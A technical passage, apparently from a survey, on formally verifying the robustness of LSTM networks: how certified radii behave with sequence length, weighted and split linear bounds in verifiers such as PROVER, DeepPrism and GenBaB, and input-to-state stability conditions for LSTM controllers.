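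This test uses one network and frames of one size, so it avoids some problems of comparing sequences of different lengths. The frames' contents still differ, but the first and last frames both contain very little ink, because MNIST digits have a blank border about four pixels wide and each of the seven frames covers four rows of the image.

However, a network can also be truly more sensitive to its early frames. Ko and colleagues found larger certified radii towards the end of the sequence in a different task, where an LSTM recognizes a digit from the pen strokes that draw it. Each frame gives the pen's displacement from the previous point, so changing one frame moves everything drawn afterwards. They attribute the pattern to this property of the data, because later frames have less influence on the overall shape and can tolerate larger changes. Accumulated error would also produce this pattern,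 so the pattern alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The exceptions show that certified radii reflect real sensitivity to some extent, and that position is only one influence on them. In Ko and colleagues' example of a "1", the starting point has a fairly large certified radius, although its error passes through the most steps. In their example of a "4", the radii are small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second, where a change would distort the digit most. In two sentences from a question classifier, the three words with the smallest radii include "name", in a question about an entity, and "mountain", in a question about a location. These are only a handful of illustrations, though, and Ko and colleagues do not report an attack on each frame separately, which would show how closely the order of the true thresholds matches that of the certified radii.

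### The number of frames

Ko and colleagues also trained LSTMs with 32 hidden units on MNIST images cut into 4, 7 or 14 frames. The table gives average radii under the L∞ norm when all the frames could vary at once.

| Frames | Pixels per frame | Certified radius | Radius of successful attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 196 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 112 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 56 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

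As the number of frames rises from 4 to 14, the certified radius halves, while the changes needed for the attacks to succeed grow by about a quarter. The true threshold lies between these two values, and the ratio between them more than doubles. Verification time rises from about four hours to a day per 1,000 images.

As the number of frames grows, the average size of successful attacks falls from 1.33 to 0.91 under L2 and from 4.97 to 2.00 under L1. These limits apply to each frame separately, so an attacker can make a larger total change across 14 frames than across 4, and the drop doesn't by itself show that networks with more frames are easier to fool. Ko and colleagues calculate that a limit of ε on each of m frames allows a total change of m^(1/p)·ε in the Lp norm. Applying this formula to their averages gives limits for the whole image.

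| Norm | Frames | Certified, whole image | Attack, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4 | 0.46 | 2.66 |
| L2 | 7 | 0.37 | 2.84 |
| L2 | 14 | 0.22 | 3.40 |
| L1 | 4 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
| L1 | 7 | 4.0 | 22.6 |
| L1 | 14 | 2.5 | 28.0 |

On this scale, the certified radius falls by about half and the attack radius rises under all three norms. L∞ needs no conversion because every pixel may change by ε however the image is cut.

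Gate products cannot fully explain why certified radii shrink as frames are added. Ko and colleagues ran the same test on plain recurrent networks, which have no gates. The certified radii of networks with 32 units fell from 0.0190 with 4 frames to 0.0131 with 7 and 0.0083 with 14, a drop of 56%, compared with 51% for the LSTMs. Feedback through the hidden state seems enough to produce a decline of this size.

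Later verifiers certify more images, but they too certify a smaller share as frames are added. The next table compares one-layer networks with 32 hidden units when every frame may be perturbed. Percentages are of the images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation.

| Networks trained by | ε | Verifier | 4 frames | 7 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryou and colleagues | 0.010 | PROVER, one plane per bound | 89% | 56% |
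| Ryou and colleagues | 0.010 | PROVER, several planes combined | 91% | 63% |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.012 | RNN-Guard | 40% | 7% |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.012 | PROVER, one plane per bound | 45% | 14% |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.012 | DeepPrism | 83% | 53% |

The drop is between 28 and 33 percentage points in every row, but the share of proofs that remains at seven frames differs greatly. It is almost two thirds for DeepPrism, a little under a third for PROVER on the same networks, and about a sixth for RNN-Guard.

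Adding layers has a different effect from adding frames. In Ryou and colleagues' test with four frames, the single-plane version of PROVER certified 89% of images with one LSTM layer, 73% with two and 65% with three. The version that combines planes certified 91%, 92% and 95%. That three-layer network contains twelve copies of an LSTM cell. A one-layer network with seven frames contains only seven, yet the combined planes certified just 63% of images on it. The number of gate products is therefore a poor predictor of certification by itself. Ryou and colleagues suggest that additional layers give the optimizer more planes to adjust, but additional frames do too, and certification falls as they are added.

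Lin and Hong tested even shorter sequences. They raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001, to a maximum of 0.1, until a verifier with one pair of bounds per nonlinearity failed. They then tried to recover the proof at that ε by splitting a few neurons' ranges. Each row covers four small LSTMs, with 4 to 32 hidden units, and 50 MNIST images per network.

| Frames | Failed before the end of the sweep | Recovered by splitting | Share recovered |
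|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 of 200 | 70 | 55% |
| 2 | 176 of 200 | 112 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 of 200 | 89 | 45% |
| 7 | 200 of 200 | 42 | 21% |

They attribute the decline after two frames to accumulated error. Each extra step adds four gate relaxations, so one split removes a smaller share of the total error. Plain tanh networks with 32 units show the same tendency on longer sequences made from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Splitting recovered 28 of 50 images with 8 frames and 10 of 50 with 32 frames.

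The failure column is harder to interpret because Lin and Hong use an L2 limit for each frame, so the same ε allows a total change √7 ≈ 2.6 times larger with seven frames than with one. Some of the additional failures may come simply from this larger set of inputs. The recovery figures have a similar problem because each image enters the refinement stage at its own ε.

### Loose bounds and real sensitivity

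Each of these experiments changes more than the number of frames. Cutting an image into more frames makes each frame smaller, which changes the shape of the input weight matrices and requires a new network. A network that reads 14 frames also has to retain information from the top of the image for longer, so training may push its forget gates closer to 1. The experiments use one trained network for each setting, so chance differences between training runs could also affect the comparison. The networks' ordinary accuracy is at least similar, at 96.1% with four frames and 96.5% with seven in Ryou and colleagues' test.

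Attacks are also an imperfect measure, because a weak search overstates the smallest harmful change. Gradient-based searches could well become worse on longer sequences, where the gradient with respect to early frames may be very small. The rise in attack radius from 0.2546 to 0.3148 could therefore mean that the 14-frame network is more robust or that the attack works less well on it.

Ko and colleagues also report CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest harmful change to an input. It divides the margin between two classes by the largest gradients found in a random sample of nearby inputs. Across the three LSTMs, the average score under L∞ rises from 0.0765 to 0.0924 and then 0.1220 as frames are added. The size of the changes found by attacks also rises, while the certified radius falls. But CLEVER does not guarantee that smaller changes are harmless, and it can be too high. Under L1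 with 14 frames, it averages 2.49, although attacks succeeded with changes averaging 2.00.

The best evidence on how much looseness contributes comes from two stronger verifiers. α,β-CROWN is a general-purpose verifier, and GenBaB extends it by splitting ranges at nonlinear operations. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reports a new test of both on Ryou and colleagues' seven-frame network, using 100 images at ε = 0.01.

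| Method | Images out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Proved by PROVER | 63 |
| Proved by α,β-CROWN without splitting | 82 |
| Proved by GenBaB | 84 |
| Not broken by an attack | 98 |

GenBaB's proofs show that the network is robust on at least 84 of the images, and the attack shows that it is robust on at most 98. Of PROVER's 37 failures, between 21 and 35 must therefore be due to loose bounds, and the other 2 to 16 to real sensitivity.

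The same reasoning applies to the drop from four frames to seven. PROVER certified 91% of images with four frames, so the true share of robust images is between 91% and 100%. With seven frames, it is between 84% and 98%. True robustness can therefore have fallen by at most 16 points, and may have risen by up to 7. PROVER's result fell by 28 points, so looseness accounts for at least 12 points of the drop and possibly all of it. This calculation ignores sampling error in each group of 100 images, but it shows that a better verifier can remove much of the apparent effect of sequence length.

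The same calculation can't be done for DeepPrism's drop from 83% with four frames to 53% with seven, because Lin and colleagues report no attack on those networks. The true share with seven frames could be anywhere from 53% to 100%. PROVER's 14% with seven frames is at least 39 points too low, since DeepPrism proved 53% on the same network. But PROVER was also at least 38 points too low with four frames, so comparing the two verifiers does not show whether the extra frames made the bounds looser or the network more fragile.

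On harder problems the undecided range can be much wider. The GenBaB experiments also include two LSTMs trained on CIFAR-10 images, with each image cut into four frames and ε = 1/255. The 100 test images for each network exclude those that an attack could break and those that a basic verifier could prove robust. GenBaB verified 20 of the 100 images for the network with 32 units and 14 for the one with 64, while PROVER verified 8 and 3. Four frames are enough to leave most of the selected images undecided by these verifiers. The upper bound of 100 from attacks follows from the selection, so it is not evidence that the unproved images are safe.

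In text classifiers, the balance can vary considerably from one dataset to another. Zhang and colleagues took 32-unit LSTMs with ordinary training and let every coordinate of every word vector change by up to 0.03. Percentages are of the whole test set.

| Reviews | Correct without perturbation | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 75.24% | 44.70% | 0.41% |
| Yelp | 79.83% | 13.37% | 0.00% |

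On Rotten Tomatoes, the attack changes the answer for about 31% of the reviews. Another 44% are undecided because the attack fails but the verifier cannot prove them safe. A more precise method might certify many of these. On Yelp, the attack succeeds on about 66% of the reviews, so even a perfect verifier could certify no more than 13.37%.

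## Choosing and splitting bounds to suit the property

If a proof fails because the bounds are loose, a verifier can try again with bounds that suit the input and property. It can choose different planes over the same ranges, which leaves a single case to prove. It can also split a range in two and find new planes for each half, but then it has two cases to prove.

### Why the tightest planes can fail

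The two-unit cell from the discussion of interval arithmetic shows that planes that are individually tight may not prove a property. Its input x lies in [−1.2, 1.2], and class 2 wins if the margin h₂ − h₁ is positive. The smallest true margin is 0.10, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.30. Ryou and colleagues used planes that minimize the volume at each gate product, which raised the lower bound to about −0.1. The bound is still negative, so it doesn't prove the property.

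For h₂ = σ(o₂)·tanh(c₂), where o₂ is the output gate's pre-activation, their method finds two different lower planes:

```
plane A:   0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01
plane B:   0.13·o₂ + 0.63·c₂ − 0.17
```

In the middle of the ranges of o₂ and c₂, the planes differ by less than 0.01, so they leave almost the same volume. At the ends of the input interval they differ much more:

| | x = −1.2 | x = 1.2 |
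|---|---|---|
| True h₂ | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Plane A | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Plane B | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Plane A has the smaller volume by a hair. If all the other planes in the cell stay the same, back-substitution gives these bounds on the margin:

```
plane A:         −0.036x − 0.057     lowest value −0.10, at x = 1.2
plane B:          0.038x − 0.074     lowest value −0.12, at x = −1.2
their average:    0.001x − 0.066     lowest value −0.07
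```

The average is better than either plane because the two slopes cancel. Volume doesn't measure this effect, because it weights every point of the rectangle equally, including pairs of o₂ and c₂ that never occur together, and doesn't depend on the planes that bound h₁. When Ryou and colleagues jointly adjusted the planes for all the products in the cell, the lower bound rose to 0.01, which proves the property.

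### Weighted planes in PROVER

The optimized version of PROVER automates this adjustment. The plain version solves one linear program for each plane, with sample points from the whole rectangle. The optimized version finds five candidates for each plane:

1. Each diagonal of the rectangle divides it into two triangles, which gives four overlapping triangles in all.
2. PROVER draws sample points from the whole rectangle and from each triangle, and solves a linear program for each of the five regions.
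3. It shifts every resulting plane until the plane is valid on the whole rectangle. A candidate from one triangle tends to fit well there and less well elsewhere.
4. It uses a weighted average of the five candidates, with weights λ₀ to λ₄ that sum to 1.

Some of the five candidates may coincide. In the two-unit cell, three of those for the lower bound on h₂ are plane A and the other two are plane B.

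An average of this kind is always sound if no weight is negative. If P_k is a lower plane for the surface h, then P_k ≤ h everywhere on the rectangle. Multiplying by a weight λ_k ≥ 0 preserves the inequality, and adding the five inequalities gives

```
Σ λ_k·P_k ≤ Σ λ_k·h = h
```

The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to 1. The argument also requires the weights to be nonnegative. With weights of 2 for plane A and −1 for plane B, the sum is still 1, but the combined plane is at 0.24 when x = −1.2, above the true value of 0.13.

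PROVER avoids negative weights by passing five unrestricted numbers through softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. It then uses gradient descent to adjust all of these weights across the network together to raise the lower bound on the class margin. The search stops as soon as the bound is positive, or after 100 rounds. Every setting of the weights gives a sound bound, so a poor search can only make the result less precise. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but it fits each plane to its own surface, without regard to the margin.

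The search can involve thousands of weights. An LSTM with 32 units and seven frames has 672 gate products, each with an upper and a lower bound, so using five weights per bound gives 6,720 weights. PROVER also repeats the search for every rival class, because the planes that rule out one class may not rule out another.

### Results by perturbation size and depth

The advantage of weighted planes over single planes grows quickly with the perturbation. Ryou and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with two LSTM layers of 32 units, allowing perturbations in all four input frames. At ε = 0.01, single planes certified 73% of the correctly classified images and weighted planes certified 92%. Raising ε by 30%, to 0.013, reduced these figures to 39% and 89%.

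The next table adds width and running times to the earlier results by depth, again at ε = 0.01 with four frames. The times are for weighted planes.

| Layers | Units per layer | Single planes | Weighted planes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 1 | 64 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |

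With one layer, weighted planes add little at this perturbation size because single planes already certify 89% of images. With three layers, weighted planes certify 30 percentage points more than single planes. Each row covers only one trained network, so differences between networks could explain the small rise from 91% to 95% with weighted planes, but the drop from 89% to 65% with single planes is too large to explain this way.

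The gains also appear on sound and motion data. On spoken digits at −70 dB, the largest perturbation tested, weighted planes certified about twice as many recordings as single planes. On Google Speech Commands, they certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. That dataset has 35 classes, so each proof requires 34 comparisons and takes longer than for the ten digits. Running times on the digits also rise with the perturbation, because the search needs more rounds to reach a positive bound.

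The largest network in these experiments recognizes six activities from phone motion sensors. It has four LSTM layers of 256 units and classifies 88% of the test data correctly. Weighted planes certified more inputs than single planes at every perturbation size. Verification took less time than for the far smaller speech classifiers because there are only five rival classes to rule out.

### Eight ways to divide the rectangle

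Lin and colleagues added the same kind of weighting to DeepPrism and tested eight ways to divide the rectangle. They used two triangles along either diagonal, PROVER's four triangles, two halves in either direction, and grids of 4, 9 and 16 smaller rectangles. The division only determines where each linear program tightens its plane. Each candidate plane must still hold on the whole rectangle, so a finer grid adds planes to the average without adding cases to prove. A grid of 16 gives 17 candidates, including the one for the whole rectangle.

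The following results are for MNIST at ε = 0.014, with every frame perturbed.

| Frames | Layers | Units per layer | 4 triangles | 4 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 72% | 93% | 96% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 49% | 71% | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 20% | 27% | 32% |

Finer divisions make the most difference in networks with two or three layers. On the two-layer network, four rectangles certified 93% of images, while DeepPrism's single planes certified only 68%, even at the smaller perturbation of 0.012. On the one-layer network with 32 units and four frames, the share of images certified varies by only four percentage points across divisions into 2 to 16 regions.

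The position of the regions can matter as much as their number. On the two-layer network, halving the rectangle in one direction certified 54%, and halving it in the other certified 86%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a grid of rectangles works better than triangles because it covers the surface more evenly.

On speech and text, every division in the next table certified more than single planes did, but at a high price in time.

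| Data | Single planes | 4 triangles | 4 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, −80 dB | 72% in 21 s | 78% in 137 s | 81% in 133 s | 85% in 292 s |
| Speech commands, −100 dB | 46% in 15 s | 52% in 201 s | 55% in 206 s | 67% in 458 s |
| Film reviews, ε = 0.07 | 59% in 23 s | 71% in 99 s | 78% in 94 s | 88% in 233 s |

Four rectangles take about as long as four triangles and certify more, so they are the better choice here. Sixteen rectangles roughly double the time again. But more planes don't always help. On speech commands at −90 dB, two halves certified 35% and sixteen rectangles only 30%, which suggests that the search for weights sometimes stops before finding the best average.

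The MNIST times show a similar pattern, rising from 30 seconds with 4 triangles to 72 seconds with 16 rectangles on the three-layer network. The published times for 9 and 16 rectangles on the two-layer network are probably a copying error, because they match the 4-rectangle times for the three-layer and 128-unit networks to the hundredth of a second.

With single planes, DeepPrism's objective gave it a lead of up to 39 percentage points over PROVER on MNIST. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of objective matters little once the verifier combines several planes, with DeepPrism slightly ahead but slower. They explain that the division and the gradient descent weaken the effect of the linear program. This fits the example of planes A and B, since a penalty on tilt applies the same preference to every product, whereas the weights can set the tilt of each plane separately to suit the margin.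 The objective may still matter in hard cases, because they also report that DeepPrism's lead on MNIST widens at larger perturbations.

### Tuning the bounds on each factor

The verifier α,β-CROWN also tunes its bounds to the property, but it bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately. For a product s·z with s in [s₁, s₂] and z in [z₁, z₂], *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* turns the choice between the two lower McCormick planes into a parameter α between 0 and 1:

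```
s·z ≥ (α·z₁ + (1−α)·z₂)·s + (α·s₁ + (1−α)·s₂)·z − α·s₁z₁ − (1−α)·s₂z₂
```

A second parameter does the same for the upper planes. All these averages are sound and leave the same volume, so the verifier can choose the one that gives the best margin.

A sigmoid has a whole family of tight bounding lines to choose from. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, describe each line by its slope a. The sigmoid has slope a at two points,

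```
x = ±arccosh(1/(2a) − 1)
```

For a given slope, the tangent to the sigmoid at the positive point with that slope can serve as an upper bound, and the tangent at the matching negative point as a lower bound. The slope therefore determines the whole line, so gradient ascent can adjust the line by changing one number, as long as the verifier keeps the slope within limits that depend on the interval. On [−1, 1], the upper line can have any slope from 0.197, where it touches the curve at the right end, to 0.236, where it also passes through the left end of the curve. Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, the same formula covers tanh after rescaling, but Chevalier and colleagues leave other S-shaped functions to future work.

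Chevalier and colleagues compared their method with α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes bounds without splitting, on randomly generated feed-forward networks with four sigmoid layers. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, their bounds were 0.03% to 1.06% tighter, and the calculation was 8 to 20 times faster. On some networks with 5 or 10 neurons per layer, their bounds were about 30% looser. Their method started from ranges from interval arithmetic, which put it at a disadvantage in precision. None of the networks was an LSTM, so the results do not show how much such lines would help at the gates.

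On the seven-frame MNIST LSTM, α,β-CROWN completed 82 proofs to PROVER's 63 without any splitting. This suggests that tuning can outweigh the advantage of bounding a gate product as a whole, but the two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product bounds.

### Branch and bound

When tuned bounds are still too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes branch and bound as the state of the art for refining such approximations in local robustness problems. The verifier picks a variable v inside the network with range [l, u] and a point p between l and u, then checks the property separately for v ≤ p and v ≥ p. Every permitted input falls into at least one of these cases, so if the property holds in both, it holds for all permitted inputs.

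Splitting an input's range in two lets the verifier draw tighter bounds on each half. If the gate s lies in [0.269, 0.731] and z in [−1, 1], the gap between a McCormick plane and the product sz is 0.231 at the centre of the rectangle. Splitting z at 0 reduces this central gap to 0.116 in each half. Splitting at 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.173 on three quarters of the rectangle and 0.058 on the remaining quarter. The average is then 0.144, compared with 0.116 for the split at 0, so the midpoint is the best place to split a product considered on its own.

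A split also restricts the inputs, because only some of them lead to a value of v in a given half. The verifier can use this information without computing the exact set. In the case v ≤ p, the term v − p is never positive, so for any β ≥ 0

```
margin ≥ margin + β·(v − p)
```

The verifier bounds the right-hand side by back-substitution and tunes β. The added term raises the linear bound at inputs that belong to the other case, so those inputs are less likely to determine the minimum.

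In Lin and Hong's example of overlapping scores, the correct class's lower bound of 0.18 is below the best rival's upper bound of 0.21. Splitting one neuron's range of [−0.04, 0.09] once, at zero, completes the proof. The bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative half, so the correct class scores higher in both.

If one of the halves had failed, the verifier would have split it again. The number of cases can double with each level of splitting, so 5 levels can give 32 cases and 20 levels can give more than a million. Verifiers keep the number down by discarding each case as soon as they prove it. For ReLU networks, the process ends in principle once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron, but in an LSTM, further splits reduce the error without ever removing it.

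Success therefore depends on which variable to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats this choice as the deciding factor for scalability on ReLU networks. Trying every candidate would mean solving two new verification problems for each, so verifiers rely on estimates that are quick to compute.

### GenBaB at the LSTM gates

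GenBaB extends branch and bound in α,β-CROWN from ReLU to general nonlinear functions, including multiplication. It can split any variable that feeds a nonlinear operation, which in an LSTM includes the pre-activations, the gate values and the cell state. An entry of c_t feeds two operations, the forget product at the next step and the tanh that produces h_t, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on both.

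GenBaB chooses the variable to split by estimating how each possible split would affect the final margin. It recalculates only the bounds on the operations directly after the variable. It then uses linear bounds stored during the first verification attempt to go directly back to the inputs, which avoids another full round of back-substitution.

GenBaB compares possible splitting points by the total area or volume between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides. If the variable feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their totals. The best point for a curve is not always zero or the midpoint. GenBaB computes good points in advance for ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. For LSTMs this takes 761 seconds, but only once per model. The table for operations with two inputs needs 800 MB, compared with 4 MB for functions of one variable.

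Tests on feed-forward networks show that choosing the right variable matters much more than choosing the right point. The tests used networks with four layers of 100 neurons each, and 100 CIFAR-10 images that had survived attacks but that a basic verifier could not certify.

| Method | Sigmoid network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 28 | 25 |
| Splitting at the midpoint, simpler choice of variable | 34 | 34 |
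| Splitting at the midpoint, GenBaB's choice of variable | 57 | 48 |
| GenBaB's choice of variable and point | 58 | 49 |

The gains on LSTMs are smaller. Splitting added only two proofs on PROVER's seven-frame network. On the two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, it raised the number of proofs from 16 to 20 with 32 units and from 9 to 14 with 64 units. The difference between PROVER and α,β-CROWN without splitting was larger in all three cases, at 19, 8 and 6 images. Splitting can add far more proofs on other architectures, and on one small vision transformer, which also contains many products, it raised the number from 3 to 72 out of a possible 92.

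No test explains the difference, but two features of LSTMs may contribute. A network with 32 units and seven frames has 896 gate and candidate pre-activations, so a single split affects only a small part of the total error. A narrower range at an early step could also narrow the ranges at all later steps, but GenBaB does not gain this benefit because, to save time, it leaves the ranges of other variables unchanged after a split.

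### Splitting neurons in time order

After splitting a neuron at step t, Lin and Hong's method reruns bound propagation from step t + 1 to the end of the sequence, separately for each half. It splits its chosen neurons in order from the earliest step to the latest, so that each split tightens as many later bounds as possible.

It chooses neurons by their SHAP scores, which estimate how much each hidden value contributes to the score of the correct class. It considers only neurons whose pre-activation range includes zero and keeps the five with the highest SHAP scores. It makes at most 31 splits, the number needed to divide every case through five levels.

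In their tests on small LSTMs, Lin and Hong split the ranges of the sigmoid and tanh gates at the point that leaves the smallest area between the bounds, the same measure that GenBaB uses. Grouped by width instead of sequence length, the results were:

| Hidden units | Failed without splitting | Recovered by splitting | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 194 of 200 | 65 | 34% |
| 8 | 189 of 200 | 98 | 52% |
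| 16 | 170 of 200 | 87 | 51% |
| 32 | 150 of 200 | 63 | 42% |

Lin and Hong suggest that the smallest networks have too few useful neurons to split, while in the widest ones each split removes a smaller share of the error. The test applies splitting just at the first ε where the ordinary method fails, so each recovered image shows only that the certified radius can grow by at least one step of 0.001.

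The results for plain networks suggest that five levels of splitting are too few for wide networks and long sequences. On digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen movements, splitting recovered 89 of 200 failures for tanh networks with 16 units, but only 4 of 200 for those with 128 units. More levels might recover more failures, but the worst-case number of cases grows exponentially with the number of levels.

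## Guarantees for sequences of any length

The LSTM verifiers described so far prove properties of sequences with a fixed number of steps, T. Such a proof does not cover step T + 1, where the cell multiplies its memory by another forget gate and adds new content. In the small ReLU network of Jacoby and colleagues, the output stays below 16 for five steps, but six consecutive inputs of 3 bring it to 18.

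A fixed T is enough for a classifier that reads one recording and stops, but a controller or monitor may run for months without resetting its memory. *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) uses an LSTM to predict the temperatures in an industrial oven. The LSTM takes one step every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. In the MNIST tests, the bounds had already loosened considerably by 14 steps. A guarantee for continuous operation instead requires finding a set of states that the cell cannot leave.

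### Invariant sets for the cell state

Suppose that no forget gate ever exceeds F, where F is below 1, that no input gate exceeds I, and that no candidate exceeds G in absolute value. For each memory entry, the cell update gives

```
|c_t| ≤ F·|c_(t−1)| + I·G
```

If the old entry satisfies |c_(t−1)| ≤ IG/(1 − F), then

```
|c_t| ≤ F·IG/(1 − F) + IG = IG/(1 − F)
```

The new entry satisfies the same bound, and so does every later one, so the set of memories within the bound is called invariant. A memory that starts at zero is inside this set. One that starts outside moves towards it, because its excess over IG/(1 − F) is multiplied by at most F at each step. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Schimperna and Magni, 2023) uses this set to analyse a controller that contains an LSTM.

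The values of F, I and G come from the weights. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021), a survey, assumes inputs between −1 and 1, which engineers can arrange by rescaling their data. Hidden values lie in the same range. A forget pre-activation therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its weights and its bias. Let z_f be the largest such sum over all memory entries, and define z_i, z_o and z_g in the same way for the input gate, output gate and candidate. Then

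```
F = σ(z_f),   I = σ(z_i),   O = σ(z_o),   G = tanh(z_g)
```

where O bounds the output gate. Finite weights always give F < 1, so on bounded inputs the memory of every LSTM stays bounded. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, prove this with the simpler bound 1/(1 − F).

The gate ranges alone allowed the memory to grow by up to 1 per step, so a fixed limit is an improvement on long sequences. But the limit can be very large, because 1/(1 − σ(z)) = 1 + e^z, which grows exponentially with the size of the forget weights. For a forget gate with 64 recurrent weights of 0.1 and no other terms, 1/(1 − F) is about 603.

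As an example, take a cell with one unit and an input x in [−1, 1]:

```
f = σ(0.5x + h + 0.5)        i = σ(0.5x + 0.5h)
g = tanh(0.5x + 0.5h)        o = σ(0.5x + 0.5h)
```

The sums are z_f = 2 and z_i = z_g = z_o = 1, so F ≈ 0.881, I ≈ 0.731 and G ≈ 0.762. The memory can never exceed 0.731·0.762/0.119 ≈ 4.67 in absolute value.

This calculation lets h take any value up to 1, although |h| is at most O·tanh(4.67) ≈ 0.73. In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) substitute this smaller range into the gate formulas and repeat the calculation. They prove that every round gives another invariant set inside the previous one. In the example, the bound on the memory falls to 3.27 after one round and settles at about 3.12. No smaller bound is possible here, because the memory approaches 3.12 if the input stays at 1. In larger networks with weights of both signs,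 the worst cases for the different gates generally can't occur together, so the limiting bound can remain loose.

### Input-to-state stability

An invariant set limits how large the memory can get, but allows a disturbance to persist inside the set forever. Control engineers usually want the effect of the starting state to fade too. Input-to-state stability (ISS) combines the two requirements. Writing s_t for the cell state and hidden state together, a network is ISS if

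```
‖s_t‖ ≤ β(‖s_0‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x_k‖ up to step t) + γ_b(‖b_g‖)
```

for every starting state, every permitted input sequence and every t. The function β grows with the size of the starting state and falls to zero as t increases. The functions γ and γ_b are zero at zero and increase from there, so small inputs can only sustain a small state. The candidate's bias b_g appears as a constant extra input because it can keep the memory away from zero even when x is zero.

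Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, derived a condition on the weights that guarantees ISS, and De Carli and colleagues derived another in 2025. Let R_g be the part of the candidate's weight matrix that multiplies the hidden state. The conditions are

```
2019:   (1 + O)·F < 1   and   (1 + O)·I·‖R_g‖₁ < 1
2025:   F + I·‖R_g‖∞ < 1
```

where ‖R_g‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖R_g‖∞ the largest row sum. For a network with several layers, it is enough that every layer satisfies the condition.

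The 2025 proof is short. Let m_t be the largest absolute value of any entry of c_t or h_t. The tanh function never enlarges a number, so the candidate is at most ‖R_g‖∞·m_(t−1) plus the contributions of the input and the bias. Substituting this into the cell update gives

```
m_t ≤ λ·m_(t−1) + I·(‖V_g‖∞·‖x_t‖∞ + ‖b_g‖∞),   λ = F + I·‖R_g‖∞
```

where V_g contains the candidate's input weights. The hidden state needs no separate condition because |h_t| ≤ |c_t|. If λ is below 1, the influence of the starting state is at most λ^t·m_0, and the contributions of the inputs add up to a finite limit. Bonassi and colleagues instead add up the absolute values of all entries of c and h, and show that this total shrinks at every step apart from what the input and bias contribute.

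Both conditions are restrictive. The sums z_f, z_i and z_o are never negative, so F, I and O are always at least 0.5. The 2019 condition therefore requires F < 1/(1 + O) ≤ 2/3. This means every forget gate must keep less than two thirds of a stored value at each step, so less than 1% of it remains after 12 steps along the direct path through the cell state. The 2025 condition permits a forget gate close to 1, but only if the candidate barely depends on the hidden state. With F = 0.95 and I = 0.7, the absolute recurrent weights into each candidate entry must add up to less than 0.071.

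De Carli and colleagues emphasize that their condition involves fewer parameters than an earlier one, F + O·I·‖R_g‖₂ < 1, because it omits the output gate, but this doesn't make it easier to satisfy. If R_g is diagonal, its 2-norm and ∞-norm are equal, and the factor O makes the earlier condition weaker. The inequalities in the 2025 proof would support the weaker condition F + O·I·‖R_g‖∞ < 1, since powers of the matrix that links successive bounds on c and h shrink to zero whenever this condition holds.

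The one-unit cell fails both conditions. The first expression in the 2019 condition equals 1.52, and the expression in the 2025 condition equals 1.25. But when the input is zero, a memory that starts at 3 with h = 0 falls below 0.1 within 15 steps. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them is not evidence of instability. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) describes the LSTM constraints as conservative and, for gated recurrent units, attributes the conservatism to worst-case norms.

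### Tests on a pH process and an oven

Bonassi and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated chemical plant that mixes acid, buffer and alkaline flows. They trained a five-unit LSTM to predict the pH from the alkaline flow, sampled every ten seconds, with the ISS condition enforced as a constraint. They used 4,400 samples for training and 2,250 for validation. After an initial transient caused by the wrong starting state, the fit was 98% (100% is a perfect match). The LSTM can therefore model this process accurately even though its forget gates never exceed 2/3.

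Their bound on the plant model's outputs is a separate result with a different kind of support. The ISS inequality does imply a bound that holds for every input sequence, but Bonassi and colleagues expected it to be too loose and estimated the output range by simulation. They drew random starting states and random input signals lasting 2,000 steps, ran the network on each, and took the largest output as the radius of the reachable set. A theorem on random sampling requires

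```
N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + 1)
```

runs to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that a new run from the same distribution exceeds the radius with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ this gives N = 2,964. The radius was about 1 in normalized units, almost the same as for the simulated plant.

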